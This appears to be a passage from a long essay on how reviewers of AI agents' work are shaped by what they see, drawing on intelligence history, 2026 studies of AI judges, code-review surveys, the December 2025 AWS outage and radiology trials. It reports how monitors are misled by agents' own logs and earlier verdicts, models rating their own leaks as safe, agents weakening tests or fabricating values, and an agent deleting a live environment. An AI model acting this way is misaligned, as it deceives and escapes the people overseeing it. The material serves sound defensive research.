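Congress loosened the wall in October 2001 with the Patriot Act, which allowed a FISA search if foreign intelligence was "a significant purpose" of it, even if it was not the main one. The FISA court rejected some of the resulting changes, but an appeal court allowed them in November 2002.

The 9/11 Commission went further and criticised the need-to-know principle itself, because it assumes that someone can tell in advance who will need a piece of information. That assumption was reasonable for most of Groves's factories but not for an investigation, where nobody knows at first which facts belong together. The Commission wanted agencies to reward sharing information. Its chairman, Thomas Kean, thought half the classified documents he had read did not need to be secret, according to the security news site OODA Loop (2004).

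Agencies then opened many of their files to each other, so one insider could take far more. In 2010, Chelsea Manning, an army intelligence analyst in Iraq, gave WikiLeaks about 250,000 State Department cables from a network the military could also use. The department responded by cutting off the network's access to its cable database. In 2013, Edward Snowden, a contractor at the NSA, leaked a huge collection of documents, including many from GCHQ, its British counterpart.

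GCHQ had moved away from strict compartments long before 2001. SIGINT Historian (2022), a blog on the history of codebreaking, describes how GCHQ replaced most of the compartments of wartime Bletchley Park with careful vetting and freer discussion among staff, while limiting which outsiders could see its reports. Vetting lets colleagues combine what they know, but it gives little protection against someone who becomes disloyal after being cleared.

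The current American rules combine sharing with need to know. Under Executive Order 13526, signed in 2009, a person may see classified information only if an agency has cleared her, she has signed a non-disclosure agreement and she needs the information for her work. A separate 2009 directive requires intelligence agencies to make their information searchable by authorised staff in other agencies, who can then ask to see it. An agency that refuses must justify its decision. After Manning's leak, another executive order required agencies to monitor their networks for disloyal insiders.

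Monitoring can catch some leaks without narrowing anyone's access. An analyst who read 50 cables a day would need almost 14 years to get through 250,000, so a system could raise an alarm long before someone had copied them all. But someone still has to act on the alarm. Jack Teixeira, an Air National Guardsman, posted secret documents online in 2022 and 2023. Superiors had noticed him looking at intelligence he didn't need but let him keep his access.

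### Someone to see the whole

Even when files are shared, someone must have the job of putting them together. In the spring of 2001, the CIA was studying an unidentified man called "Mukhtar", who seemed to be planning attacks. In June, it learned that Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, whom it did not yet connect closely with al-Qaeda, was recruiting people to travel to the United States. On 28 August, a cable to the unit tracking Bin Laden reported that Mohammed's nickname was Mukhtar. The CIA had all three pieces of information, but nobody connected them. According to the 9/11 Commission, responsibility for Mohammed had passed to a branch that caught fugitives and did not do analysis.

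Groves could keep thousands of people ignorant because he knew how their work fitted together. In 2001, nobody knew how the different parts of the search for al-Qaeda fitted together. But a person who receives all the information may miss things because there are too many reports, and if she is disloyal, she can reveal everything.

A searchable index can help bring scattered facts together without giving every investigator access to the files. If the New York agents had been able to search for Mihdhar's name in June 2001 and see that the CIA held a restricted file on him, they would have known whom to ask, even without permission to open it. The index would need protection too, because a spy could use it to learn whom the agency was watching.

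## AI models as reviewers: experiments on what they are shown

A developer who uses an AI model to review an agent's work can control the reviewer's information far more exactly than an intelligence agency can control its staff's. A model normally starts each conversation without memory of earlier ones, and it receives only its *context*, the text and images the developer supplies. The developer has to decide whether to include the author's identity, an earlier verdict, the agent's execution trace, or only the finished work.

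In 2026, several research groups varied what AI reviewers were shown while keeping the work under review the same. The reviewers often did worse when they saw someone else's conclusions, but they also did worse without a full record of what the agent had done.

### Reviewing in the same conversation

A coding agent often writes a patch, which is a set of changes to a program, and is then asked in the same conversation whether the patch is correct. This takes little extra computation because the model has already processed the conversation, but the model is reviewing its own work. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), from the AI developer Anthropic and the research programme MATS, tested how much this matters. They had ten models rate the same action in three settings. In the first, the action appeared in a new conversation as material from the user. In the second,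 it appeared as the model's own earlier message. In the third, the model produced the action and rated it in a single reply.

In one experiment, GPT-5 wrote patches for real software bugs and rated them. The researchers ran a set of tests on each patch to see whether it worked, then measured how well the ratings separated working patches from faulty ones using AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen faulty one, with ties counting as half. Random ratings would score 0.5, and perfect separation would score 1.

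| Where GPT-5 rated its patch | AUROC | Good-bad pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| In a new conversation | 0.99 | 1 in 100 |
| After its own earlier message | 0.92 | 8 in 100 |
| In the same reply | 0.89 | 11 in 100 |

The decline came mostly from higher ratings for bad patches. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Changes in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer.

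Stating who wrote the work had little effect. In a new conversation, a model's average rating typically stayed within half a point out of ten whether the prompt named the model itself, another model or nobody as the author. Whether the model had actually written the work mattered more. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches presented as its own earlier message, the AUROC stayed at 0.99. The model seems to recognise its own work, but Khullar and colleagues do not know how.

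This makes the problem easy to miss. Developers often test a reviewer on a fixed set of examples that people or other models wrote. On those examples, a follow-up question can look as reliable as a new conversation, but that result would mislead developers if the model later reviewed its own work.

Starting a new conversation is a simple remedy. It goes further than the IIA's twelve-month wait for human auditors, because the model keeps no memory of having done the work. Giving one model more time to reason did not consistently reduce the bias. However, all the models tested came out in 2024 or 2025, and the tasks were much shorter than many real ones. A new conversation also can't supply knowledge that the model lacks, so a model that wrote a faulty patch because it misunderstood the program may misunderstand it again when reviewing the patch.

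### Reputation, wording and an earlier verdict

A new conversation can still contain information that sways the reviewer. Software review tools often give a model the author's name, a description of the change and the results of other checks, along with the code. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (Shahriar, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 435 pieces of C and C++ code with a security flaw and 435 matching pieces without one. The study changed only the text around each piece. Different versions described the author as distinguished or inexperienced, framed the task differently, or reported that an earlier check had found the code safe or vulnerable.

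These cues affected every model to some degree, though not always in the same direction. When the prompt reported an earlier verdict of "vulnerable" instead of "safe", the share of flawed code that Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged rose by 28 percentage points, but the share of sound code it flagged also rose, by 32 points. For GPT-5.2, the two shares fell by 9 and 11 points.

Across all the models and cues, detections and false alarms rose and fell almost equally. On average, when the share of flawed code a model flagged rose by one percentage point, the share of sound code it flagged rose by 0.994 points. Suppose a reviewer flags 60 of 100 flawed pieces and 58 of 100 sound ones. If a cue makes it flag 20 more of each, it will catch 80 flaws instead of 60, but still only about 51% of its warnings will be right. Some of the extra detections also failed to identify the actual flaw. In nine cases,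 GPT-5.2 flagged a flawed piece only when the prompt described a distinguished author, and it named the flaw in two of them.

The result is weaker evidence about skilled reviewers, because these models performed close to chance. Half of the code was flawed, so flagging pieces at random would be right about 50% of the time, and the models were right 49% to 55% of the time. A reviewer like this has little skill for a cue to reduce, and it can hardly flag more flawed code without also flagging more sound code.

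The researchers also paired every version of the text with every piece of code, so the cues could not help. In practice, an earlier check that is usually right is evidence, and a reviewer who can't see it may make more mistakes.

The experiment still supports hiding the author's name, because the same code should face the same standard whoever wrote it. The developer can then decide how cautious the reviewer should be, instead of letting this vary with the author's reputation. But hiding the name only removes the shift in the reviewer's standard. To make the reviewer better at telling good code from bad, the developer has to find a better model or give the reviewer better evidence.

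### The agent's own account

An execution trace can be much more persuasive than an author's name, because it looks like a record of facts. In *Don't Read the Log*, Xu (2026) studied agents that make videos. The agent plans a scene and sends instructions to a video generator. A judge model then decides whether the clip shows what the user asked for.

Xu generated clips from prompts with two events, such as a woman picking up a mug and then drinking from it, and labelled them by hand. The second event happened in 50 clips and did not happen in the other 59, though in those the person often came close to doing it. Each judge received 16 still frames from a clip, with or without the agent's log. Three of the judges were *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run, with 7, 8 and 32 billion parameters (a rough measure of a model's size). The others were commercial models.

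| Judge | Failed clips accepted from frames alone | With a favourable log | With the log and an instruction to ignore it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion | 17% | 78% | 63% |
| Qwen3-VL, 8 billion | 19% | 90% | 54% |
| Qwen3-VL, 32 billion | 7% | 83% | 41% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 12% | 14% | 12% |
| GPT-5.5 | 9% | 9% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The log in this test falsely recorded that a check had found both events in the clip. A judge could reasonably give some weight to such a check. Xu also tried a plainer log, which contained only the plan and a note that the generator had finished without an error. With this log, the 8-billion-parameter judge still accepted 72% of a set of 36 failed clips, and the 32-billion-parameter judge accepted 25%.

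The plainer log recorded only what the agent had intended and that a program had run. It would have been the same whether or not the woman drank, so it contained no evidence about the clip. Telling the open-weight judges to use only the frames reduced the effect but did not remove it, just as a panel member who promises to ignore a price can't reliably do so.

The log had almost no effect on the commercial models' judgements, but two of the models were tested on only some of the clips. Claude Opus 5 accepted one of the ten failed clips it judged, both with and without the log. With so few clips, the 95% confidence interval for its error rate with the log runs from under 1% to about 45%. GPT-5.4-mini judged all 109 clips, so its result is more convincing.

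A developer still can't assume that a leading commercial model will ignore every misleading cue, since in Shahriar's experiment Claude Sonnet 4.6 reacted strongly to an earlier verdict. Xu argues that text influences a judge most when the judge is uncertain. This fits the code experiment, where the models could barely tell flawed code from sound code. It also fits a second set of clips, where people's actions were clearly different and a favourable log made little difference. Even in that set, however, an unfavourable log led the open-weight judges to reject most of the correct clips, so uncertainty can't be the whole explanation.

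### Showing only the evidence each requirement needs

Xu proposes *least-privilege judging*, named after the computer security rule that a user should have only the access a task requires. It restricts information by question instead of by person. Someone first labels each requirement with the kind of evidence that can settle it. The judge then gets only the frames when deciding whether the woman drinks from the mug, and only the trace when deciding whether the agent wrote a plan before it generated the clip. Because captions in the video may repeat the plan, software also finds and blurs any text in the frames.

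To measure the benefit, Xu simulated a cycle of checking and repair with the 36 failed clips. Each time the judge rejected a clip, the agent could make a new one, for up to four rounds.

| Judge | Clips that really met the requirement in the end, with the log | With frames only |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, 8 billion | 28% | 86% |
| Qwen3-VL, 32 billion | 75% | 92% |

With the log, the 8-billion-parameter judge ended up passing every clip, though 72% of them were still wrong. This happened even when the agent honestly tried to make a new clip after every rejection, because the judge had accepted most of the failures on first review. If a judge wrongly accepts a share *a* of failed work on first review, the agent can fix at most 1 − *a* of it, however good it is at repairs. Hiding the log from the 8-billion-parameter judge tripled the cost, mainly because the agent had to redo the clips that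 had failed.

On four requirements about how the agent had worked, the judge was right 89% to 100% of the time with the trace alone, about as often as when it also had the frames.

These results come from a small set of clips, a simulation and one family of judges. The method also depends on knowing beforehand which evidence bears on each requirement. This is easy for a task involving a mug, but much harder when a reviewer is looking for faults that nobody has listed.

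### What a reviewer misses without the trace

Some faults leave no sign in the finished work. An agent might put a plausible bank balance in a financial report without looking it up, and only the trace would show this. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) tested how well reviewers catch such faults. Most of the researchers work for Scale AI, which supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, and one of the reviewers they tested, Sauron, was their own.

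The researchers prepared 637 pairs of agent runs on personal-assistant tasks, planting a fault in only one run of each pair. Two existing reviewers, Gandalf and Autorubric, normally work without the trace, so they ran each reviewer with and without it.

| Reviewer | Faults caught | Clean runs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Gandalf without the trace | 52% | 43% |
| Gandalf with the trace | 74% | 7% |
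| Autorubric without the trace | 51% | 68% |
| Autorubric with the trace | 84% | 13% |
| Sauron (uses the trace) | 97% | 2% |

Without the trace, Gandalf was only slightly better than guessing, and Autorubric flagged clean runs more often than faulty ones. Seeing the trace both increased the number of faults they caught and reduced their false alarms, unlike the cues in Shahriar's experiment.

The size of the improvement depends partly on the researchers' choice of faults, many of which were visible only in the trace. On 100 tasks without planted faults, Gandalf did almost as well without the trace as Sauron did with it. Gandalf scored 0.92 and Sauron 0.96 on F1, a measure that combines the share of failures a reviewer catches with the share of its warnings that are right. On a set that included both ordinary tasks and tasks with planted faults, Sauron's F1 score fell by 0.15 when the researchers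 hid the trace.

A reviewer can have the whole trace and still fail to compare it with the results. In one group of faulty runs, the agent's claims did not match the files it left. Even with the trace, Gandalf and Autorubric flagged these runs less often than clean ones.

Sauron makes the comparison in separate steps. One model investigates the trace and the files and proposes claims, such as "the account lookup returned $200", and must cite where the evidence for each claim is. Software checks exact values against the source. If a claim needs interpretation, a second model checks whether the cited passage supports it. The second model is given only the claim and the passage, so it can't adopt the investigator's reasoning. Removing the second model lowered the F1 score by 0.03 and the cost by about a third, so a developer might reasonably leave it out for low-stakes work.

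These results are compatible with Xu's, because a trace contains both evidence and the agent's own conclusions. Xu's judges could decide whether a woman was drinking without either, but a reviewer of a financial report needs the result of the account lookup. The reviewer could examine that result before reading the agent's statement that the report is correct.

### Two judges with different evidence

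Setia, Neekhra and Gupta (2026), in *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World*, compared a judge that reads the record of an agent's actions with one that inspects what the agent left behind. In their example, an agent emails a presentation to a group, as the user asked. The record looks routine, but the group includes someone outside the company, which a judge can discover only by looking up the group's members.

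The researchers used the same model and the same definition of harm for both judges. Both gave a verdict on 127 cases in which the agent had done harm.

| | Inspecting judge caught it | Inspecting judge missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Record judge caught it | 66 | 10 |
| Record judge missed it | 33 | 18 |

The record judge caught 60% of the harms, the inspecting judge caught 78%, and together they caught 86%. In most of the ten cases that only the record judge caught, the agent had followed a harmful instruction without changing anything the inspecting judge could see. The inspecting judge also could not tell a deleted file from one that had never existed.

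Of the 127 harms, 18 were missed by both judges, compared with about 11 if their misses had been independent. The correlation between their misses was about 0.26, almost the same as for the two checkers with smudged delivery slips. The reason may be similar, since some harms are hard to recognise from either kind of evidence. The judges were also the same model, so they may have shared its weaknesses.

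Using both judges raises more false alarms. In the one set of cases with enough harmless runs to measure this, the record judge wrongly flagged 6 of 86. Counting a run as flagged when either judge flagged it increased the false alarms to 15 and the harms caught from 41 to 47 out of 61. If one run in 100 were harmful, adding the second judge would catch about one more harm in every 1,000 runs and raise about 100 more false alarms. Setia and colleagues suggest using the inspecting judge for occasional examinations instead of constant monitoring.

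A developer could also treat disagreement between the judges as a reason to review a case again. In the same set, the judges agreed on 84% of cases and were wrong in 15% of those. The other 16% could go to a person, who would know that the evidence was mixed. By comparison, flagging a case whenever either judge objected gave a verdict on every case but was wrong in 20% of them.

When Setia and colleagues gave one judge everything, including the record, it used its tools 12.6 times per case on average, compared with 24.1 times for the judge without the record. They conclude that a judge with an account of what happened stops investigating.

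That may be too harsh, because a judge can also use the record to decide where to look. In the set with 61 harms, the judge with both kinds of evidence caught 69%, while the inspecting judge caught 64% with twice the effort. But the inspecting judge and a separate record judge together caught 77%, with one more false alarm than the combined judge. This supports keeping the two judges separate if a developer can afford it, since the inspecting judge alone cost about 1.7 times as much as the combined judge and the record judge adds to that. The separate judges caught only five more harms than the combined judge, so another set of cases could give a different result.

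### When the reviewer gets a shortened record

Agents can take hundreds of steps, and developers often shorten the record before a reviewer sees it. In *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?*, Sheshanarayana and Goli (2026) tested how this affects the reviewer's verdict. They took about 2,200 cases from four existing collections of agent runs and shortened each in three ways. One version merged several steps into a single higher-level action, another showed only the result of work the agent had delegated, and the last removed much of the earlier history. Seven models then reviewed the full and shortened versions.

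Merging steps lost 31.0% of the verdicts that had been correct on the full record, hiding delegated work lost 30.9%, and removing history lost 20.3%. Sheshanarayana and Goli count a verdict as lost if the reviewer either changes to a wrong answer or gives no usable answer. These two outcomes have quite different consequences, and how often each occurs depends on how the reviewer works.

| How the model reviewed runs with merged steps | Changed to a wrong verdict | Gave no usable verdict |
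|---|---|---|
| Judged directly | 15.8% | 0.7% |
| Cited its evidence before judging | 10.6% | 24.0% |
| Cited its evidence, then audited its own verdict | 9.4% | 39.9% |

Judging directly left the fewest cases without a verdict but produced the most wrong verdicts. A reviewer that reports it can't decide is safer if somebody then looks at the full record, but it is of little use if the developer treats the lack of a verdict as approval.

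Restoring the missing steps recovered 85.5% of the lost verdicts. Missing evidence does not explain all of the losses, because in a smaller test with two models, asking again with the same shortened record recovered 23% to 33% of them. Restoring the exact steps recovered 74% to 83%. The study also starts only from correct verdicts, so it does not measure how many wrong verdicts a shorter record might have corrected.

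Reviewers that could ask for missing steps still lost 25.0% of their correct verdicts when the steps were merged, perhaps because they could not tell what they were missing. In these tests, a fixed program shortened the records. An agent that writes its own summary also chooses what to leave out, as the accounting staff did when they gave WorldCom's auditors an explanation.

### Dividing one review among several roles

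A developer can also split a review into parts and give each part different information. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, describe a system with six roles, each performed by an AI model. An ordinary computer program passes information between the roles and works out the verdict, so no model can award a pass. The review proceeds roughly as follows:

1. The *extractor* reads the task, the record and the answer, and lists the claims on which the work depends. It never sees the results of any checks.
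2. The *obligation compiler* turns each claim into conditions that somebody can test. For the final result, it sees only the task and basic information about the starting files. It doesn't see the agent's work or the agent's account of it.
3. The *critic* looks for missing conditions and for conditions that would reject correct work.
4. The *oracle* proposes a way to test each condition, the *executor* runs the test, and the *judger* reviews whether the evidence is good enough.

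The agent can't redefine the job if the compiler never sees the agent's account. Suppose a user asks for a program that sorts any list, and the agent writes one that works only on the three lists in the supplied tests. The agent might describe its goal as passing those tests. A compiler that read this description might accept the narrower goal, but one that sees only the user's request has no reason to.

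Listing the claims before running any checks resembles sequential unmasking, because the results can't influence which claims the system examines. The program also doesn't rely on the agent's record alone to decide whether the finished files meet a condition. This combines separation of duties with limits on information.

Sun and colleagues, from Imperial College London and Microsoft Research, tested the system on 36 computer tasks, each with five recorded attempts, some successful and some not. The system ranked a successful attempt first on 30 tasks. The same model did so on 24 when it scored the attempts directly from their transcripts.

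The scoring favours systems that produce ties. When several attempts tied for first place, the researchers gave credit if any of them was successful. A system that gave all five attempts the same verdict would therefore get full marks without telling them apart. The new system sorts attempts into a few categories, so it probably produces more ties than one that gives numerical scores.

The comparison also can't show how much the division of information contributed, because the six-role system could run programs and inspect the finished files, while the simpler one only read transcripts. A better test would run the same six roles twice, once with the information divided and once with every role seeing everything.

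### Does a different model add independence?

Having a different model review the work avoids the bias that Khullar and colleagues found, but so does using the same model in a new conversation. Khullar and colleagues also cite earlier work by Spiliopoulou and colleagues, who found that models tend to prefer the output of closely related models, so a second model from the same family may be a poor choice.

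Even a stronger second model adds little if it sees the first one's verdict. In Xu's repair simulation, the 32-billion-parameter judge accepted 25% of failed clips when it saw the plain log, and 69% when the log also included the 8-billion-parameter judge's verdict. Xu estimates that the larger judge followed the smaller one's verdict 92% of the time. It would have accepted only 8% of the failed clips from the frames alone. The larger judge was in much the same position as the second nurse in a primed check.

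Hiding the first verdict doesn't guarantee independence either, because different models can respond to the same prompt in the same way. Shahriar and colleagues tested eight models from seven developers and found that changing how the prompt framed the task shifted all of them in the same direction. Someone who gave them all the same prompt might mistake their agreement for independent confirmation. Varying the wording between reviewers, or giving them only the task and the evidence, would make this less likely.

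It is still unclear how often models from different developers miss the same faults when neither sees the other's answer. Their separate error rates don't show this overlap. When shown only the frames, GPT-5.4-mini accepted 12% of Xu's failed clips and the 8-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted 19%. If their errors were independent, about 2% of the failed clips would get past both. If Qwen also accepted every failed clip that GPT-5.4-mini accepted, 12% would get past both, and using the two together would catch no more failures than GPT-5.4-mini alone.

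A developer can measure how much two models' oversights overlap by giving both the same faulty work and counting the faults that both miss. The work should come from the agent the models will review, since a reviewer that does well on patches from other sources may be much more lenient with its own.

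## People who check AI work: who approves it and when they see the AI's answer

A second AI model may miss the same faults as the first, so many organisations still want a person to approve an agent's work. LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, surveyed 377 software engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe (Kerner, 2026, *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents that ...*). In the survey, 82% said developers manually reviewed most or all AI-written code before merging it. But 58% said they understood the intent of such code without understanding every detail, and 11% said they mostly checked that it ran and passed its tests.

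The survey also found that 47% of respondents' organisations relied on AI agents to review the code those agents had written. This doesn't contradict the 82%, because an agent and a person can both review the same change. The 47% figure doesn't show whether the agents reviewed their code in the same conversation or a new one, a difference that mattered a great deal in the experiments by Khullar and colleagues. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey and benefits if readers worry about how companies review code now.

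### Twice as many changes to review

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines how review changed at one software company, using data on 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By the end of the study period, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored.

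| | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21 | 44 |
| Pull requests reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled. Reviewers handled most of the extra load by approving changes without comment.

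The usual measures of quality changed little. Developers merged 85% of pull requests, down from 91%, and the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change (reverts) fell slightly.

The merge rate is a weak measure of review quality, because it is high both when a reviewer approves everything and when a reviewer finds every fault and has the author fix it before merging.

Reverts are more informative, because careless review should let through more faults that somebody later has to undo. But the revert rate can fall even as review gets worse, if AI makes faults easier to repair with new changes. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 changes contain a fault, and that reviewers used to catch 60 of these faults and now catch 30. The number that get through rises from 40 to 70. If the team used to revert one in ten of those and repair the rest, it made four reverts per 1,000 changes. If it now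 reverts only one in 20, it makes 3.5.

He and colleagues partly tested for this. In the two weeks after merging an AI-authored change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the code base than to open a new feature. However, the researchers could not link particular fixes to particular changes, and they had no data on outages or on how hard the code will be to maintain. Their conclusion that quality did not suddenly collapse seems right, but they could have missed a slower decline.

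Estimates from other projects vary widely. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no trace of AI, and the share was typically about eight percentage points lower for those that showed traces of AI. The gap disappears when the analysis weights by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may account for it. *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, found that most pull requests by people working with AI closed without explicit review. Developers with little previous stake in the code got their AI-assisted changes approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did.

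Even when a code change is reviewed, only one person may have handled it. Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026) describes a study by Raida and Hou of 25,264 pull requests that AI agents opened on the code-sharing site GitHub in mid-2025. In 78.9% of them, a single developer reviewed the agent's code, made any corrections and merged it. If that developer had also given the agent the task, they were reviewing work that was partly their own.

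### Separating an agent's duties

An agent that can write a change, edit the tests, approve the result and release it to the live system has powers much like Leeson's at Barings. Suppose the council asks an agent to fix its invoice program, which has been paying for 36 chairs when the delivery slip shows 30.

The agent needs its own account. Agents often work under the account of whoever is using them, so the log records the agent's change as the developer's, and the agent can do everything she can. If the agent has a separate account, the council can see what the agent did and limit its permissions without limiting hers.

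A separate account also lets the council enforce the rule that nobody approves their own change. The rule should treat an agent and the developer directing it as one author. Otherwise the developer could approve the agent's work as if it were a colleague's, or tell a second agent to approve it. A second agent reviewing in a new conversation may still find faults, but its approval shouldn't count as independent if the developer can tell it what to conclude.

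The agent should be able to run the important tests but not change them. If a test checks that the program withholds payment for six missing chairs, an agent could pass it either by repairing the program or by altering the test to expect payment. A weakened test may do no harm at first but let faults through for years. When a legitimate change requires new tests, somebody else should approve them. Projects often give changes to tests the least attention. According to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), most projects review nearly everything, but among those that merge some changes unreviewed, 69% of agents' changes to tests went unreviewed, compared with 25% of their bug fixes.

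Finally, a named person should decide whether to release the change. In its survey, LeadDev asked who was accountable when one agent writes code, another reviews it and an automated system merges it. Kerner reports that 48% chose the person who requested the change and only 14% the person who approved it. If the council doesn't decide beforehand who is accountable, the requester may assume that the approver examined the change, while the approver assumes that the requester will be held responsible for it.

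All this is hard for a small team, and a second person can't examine every change properly if agents write thousands. Harjot Gill, CodeRabbit's chief executive, suggests sorting changes by the damage they could do, whoever wrote them. Changes to payments, access rules or the structure of a database would go to an engineer responsible for that area. CodeRabbit releases most of its low-risk changes without human review, but restores it for developers who keep releasing risky changes without asking for a review. Sorting is the weak point, since 68% of the survey's respondents said reviewers didn't consistently know which changes needed closer scrutiny. A company could have someone review a random sample of the supposedly low-risk changes, much as Gujarat had colleges repeat a sample of its auditors' readings.

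### The AWS outage of December 2025

In December 2025, a service at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, had an outage. The Financial Times blamed Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent. According to GeekWire's summary of that report, four people familiar with the matter said that engineers had let Kiro make changes, that it had decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and that the outage lasted 13 hours.

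Amazon published a rebuttal attributing the outage to "user error", specifically a misconfigured role (a set of permissions). It said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. The outage affected only Cost Explorer, which helps customers track their spending, in one of 39 regions, and no customer enquired about it. A spokesperson told The Stack that an engineer had been using a role with broader permissions than expected, and that Kiro by default asks for authorisation before acting. The Financial Times also reported a second incident involving AI tools, which Amazon said had happened in a part of the company outside AWS.

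Both accounts could be true, since the agent may have made a bad decision and also had permissions that it should not have had. On either account, a separate identity with narrower permissions could have stopped the deletion. Kiro's request for authorisation is a weaker protection, because the engineer who set the task may also approve the request. Amazon's new safeguards include mandatory peer review for access to live systems, which brings in a second person.

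### Doctors who saw a wrong answer

A second person also has to disagree with the AI when it is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists found this difficult. The 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) while seeing suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

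| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

The AI was simulated and was wrong 30% of the time, and few hospitals would keep using a product with that error rate. But even the most experienced radiologists failed to catch its wrong suggestions more than half the time.

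Good advice can help just as strongly. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which correct AI advice made a correct decision ten times as likely, while wrong advice left them less accurate than they were with no advice. The tenfold figure presumably refers to odds, so correct advice would raise a 50% chance of being right to 91%.

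One remedy is to have people think before they rely on the AI. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested three ways of doing this with 199 people, who had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, wait for it, or ask for it. These designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than explaining the suggestions did. People tended to dislike the designs that worked best, and those who enjoy thinking hard benefited more than others.

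Deciding before seeing the AI's answer doesn't fully protect people from being misled by it. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, doctors diagnosed rare blood diseases, saw an AI model's answer and then tried again. When the model's answer was biased, their second attempts were often no better than their first, and sometimes worse. Showing them the model's reasoning before a third attempt did not help. The estimated effect is large, with an odds ratio of 46, but the confidence interval runs from 6 to 5,868, so only the effect's direction is at all certain. The measure also combines doctors whom the model misled with doctors who sensibly kept their original answer.

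Deciding first also takes time. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 randomised trial with 50 doctors, in which those who could use an AI model spent 519 seconds on each case and the others spent 565. Requiring a full diagnosis before doctors see the AI's answer would probably remove that small saving, which could be due to chance. The trial also suggests that teaching doctors only to distrust AI would be a mistake. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than doctors without it, but doctors with access to it scored only two points higher, so they seem to have ignored a lot of good advice.

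### The case for showing the AI's answer

Breast screening provides the best evidence that people can work well with an AI's answer in front of them. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports results from MASAI, a large randomised trial in Sweden. In the standard group, two radiologists independently read each woman's mammogram. In the other group, software first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the mammograms that scored 10 and one read the rest, and they could see the software's assessment.

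Telegraph India's *AI-supported mammography more effective than standard screening* gives the main counts. An *interval cancer* is one diagnosed between a clear screening result and the woman's next screening.

| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
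| False positives | 1.5% | 1.4% |

The radiologists' reading workload fell by 44% because about 90% of the mammograms needed only one reader. That works out at about 110 readings per 100 women instead of 200.

The 12% fall in interval cancers could be due to chance, since the counts are compatible with anything from about 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial was designed to show only that the AI-supported method was not appreciably worse on this measure, and it did.

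The rise in cancers found at screening is much clearer, but its benefit is harder to judge. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening and only 11 fewer interval cancers. Since the trial assigned women at random, both groups presumably started with about the same number of cancers. Without AI, most of the other 65 would therefore probably have been found after the two-year follow-up, or never. An expert panel, in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, thinks the extra detection was a benefit, because most of the additional cancers were small, invasive ones that had not spread to the lymph nodes.

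MASAI used one AI system, one type of mammography machine and mostly experienced radiologists (The Straits Times, *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds*). Experienced radiologists were also the hardest to mislead in Dratsch's experiment.

The trial didn't compare showing the AI's answer with hiding it, because the standard group had no AI. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes another study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. Any mammogram above a set risk score then went to a joint discussion, even if neither radiologist had selected it. This method also did better than two radiologists alone, although it saves less of their time.

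MASAI saved work mostly by using the score to decide how many people should read each mammogram, and the readers don't need to see the score for that. Showing it is riskiest when the software misses a cancer, because a lone reader sees a reassuring score and has no colleague to correct her. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that, in Norwegian data on the version MASAI used, 87% of the cancers found at screening had a score of 10. The other 13% would have gone to a single reader. A clinic could mix the mammograms assigned to one reader with those assigned to two, and reveal each score after the first reading, though nobody has shown that this would find more cancers than MASAI's method.

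### When to show it and when to wait

Whether an AI's answer improves a decision depends partly on how often the answer is wrong. Call the chance of a wrong answer e. Let R be how often people are right after seeing a correct answer, W how often they are right after seeing a wrong one, and A how often they are right with no AI. Showing the answer improves accuracy when:

e < (R − A) / (R − W)

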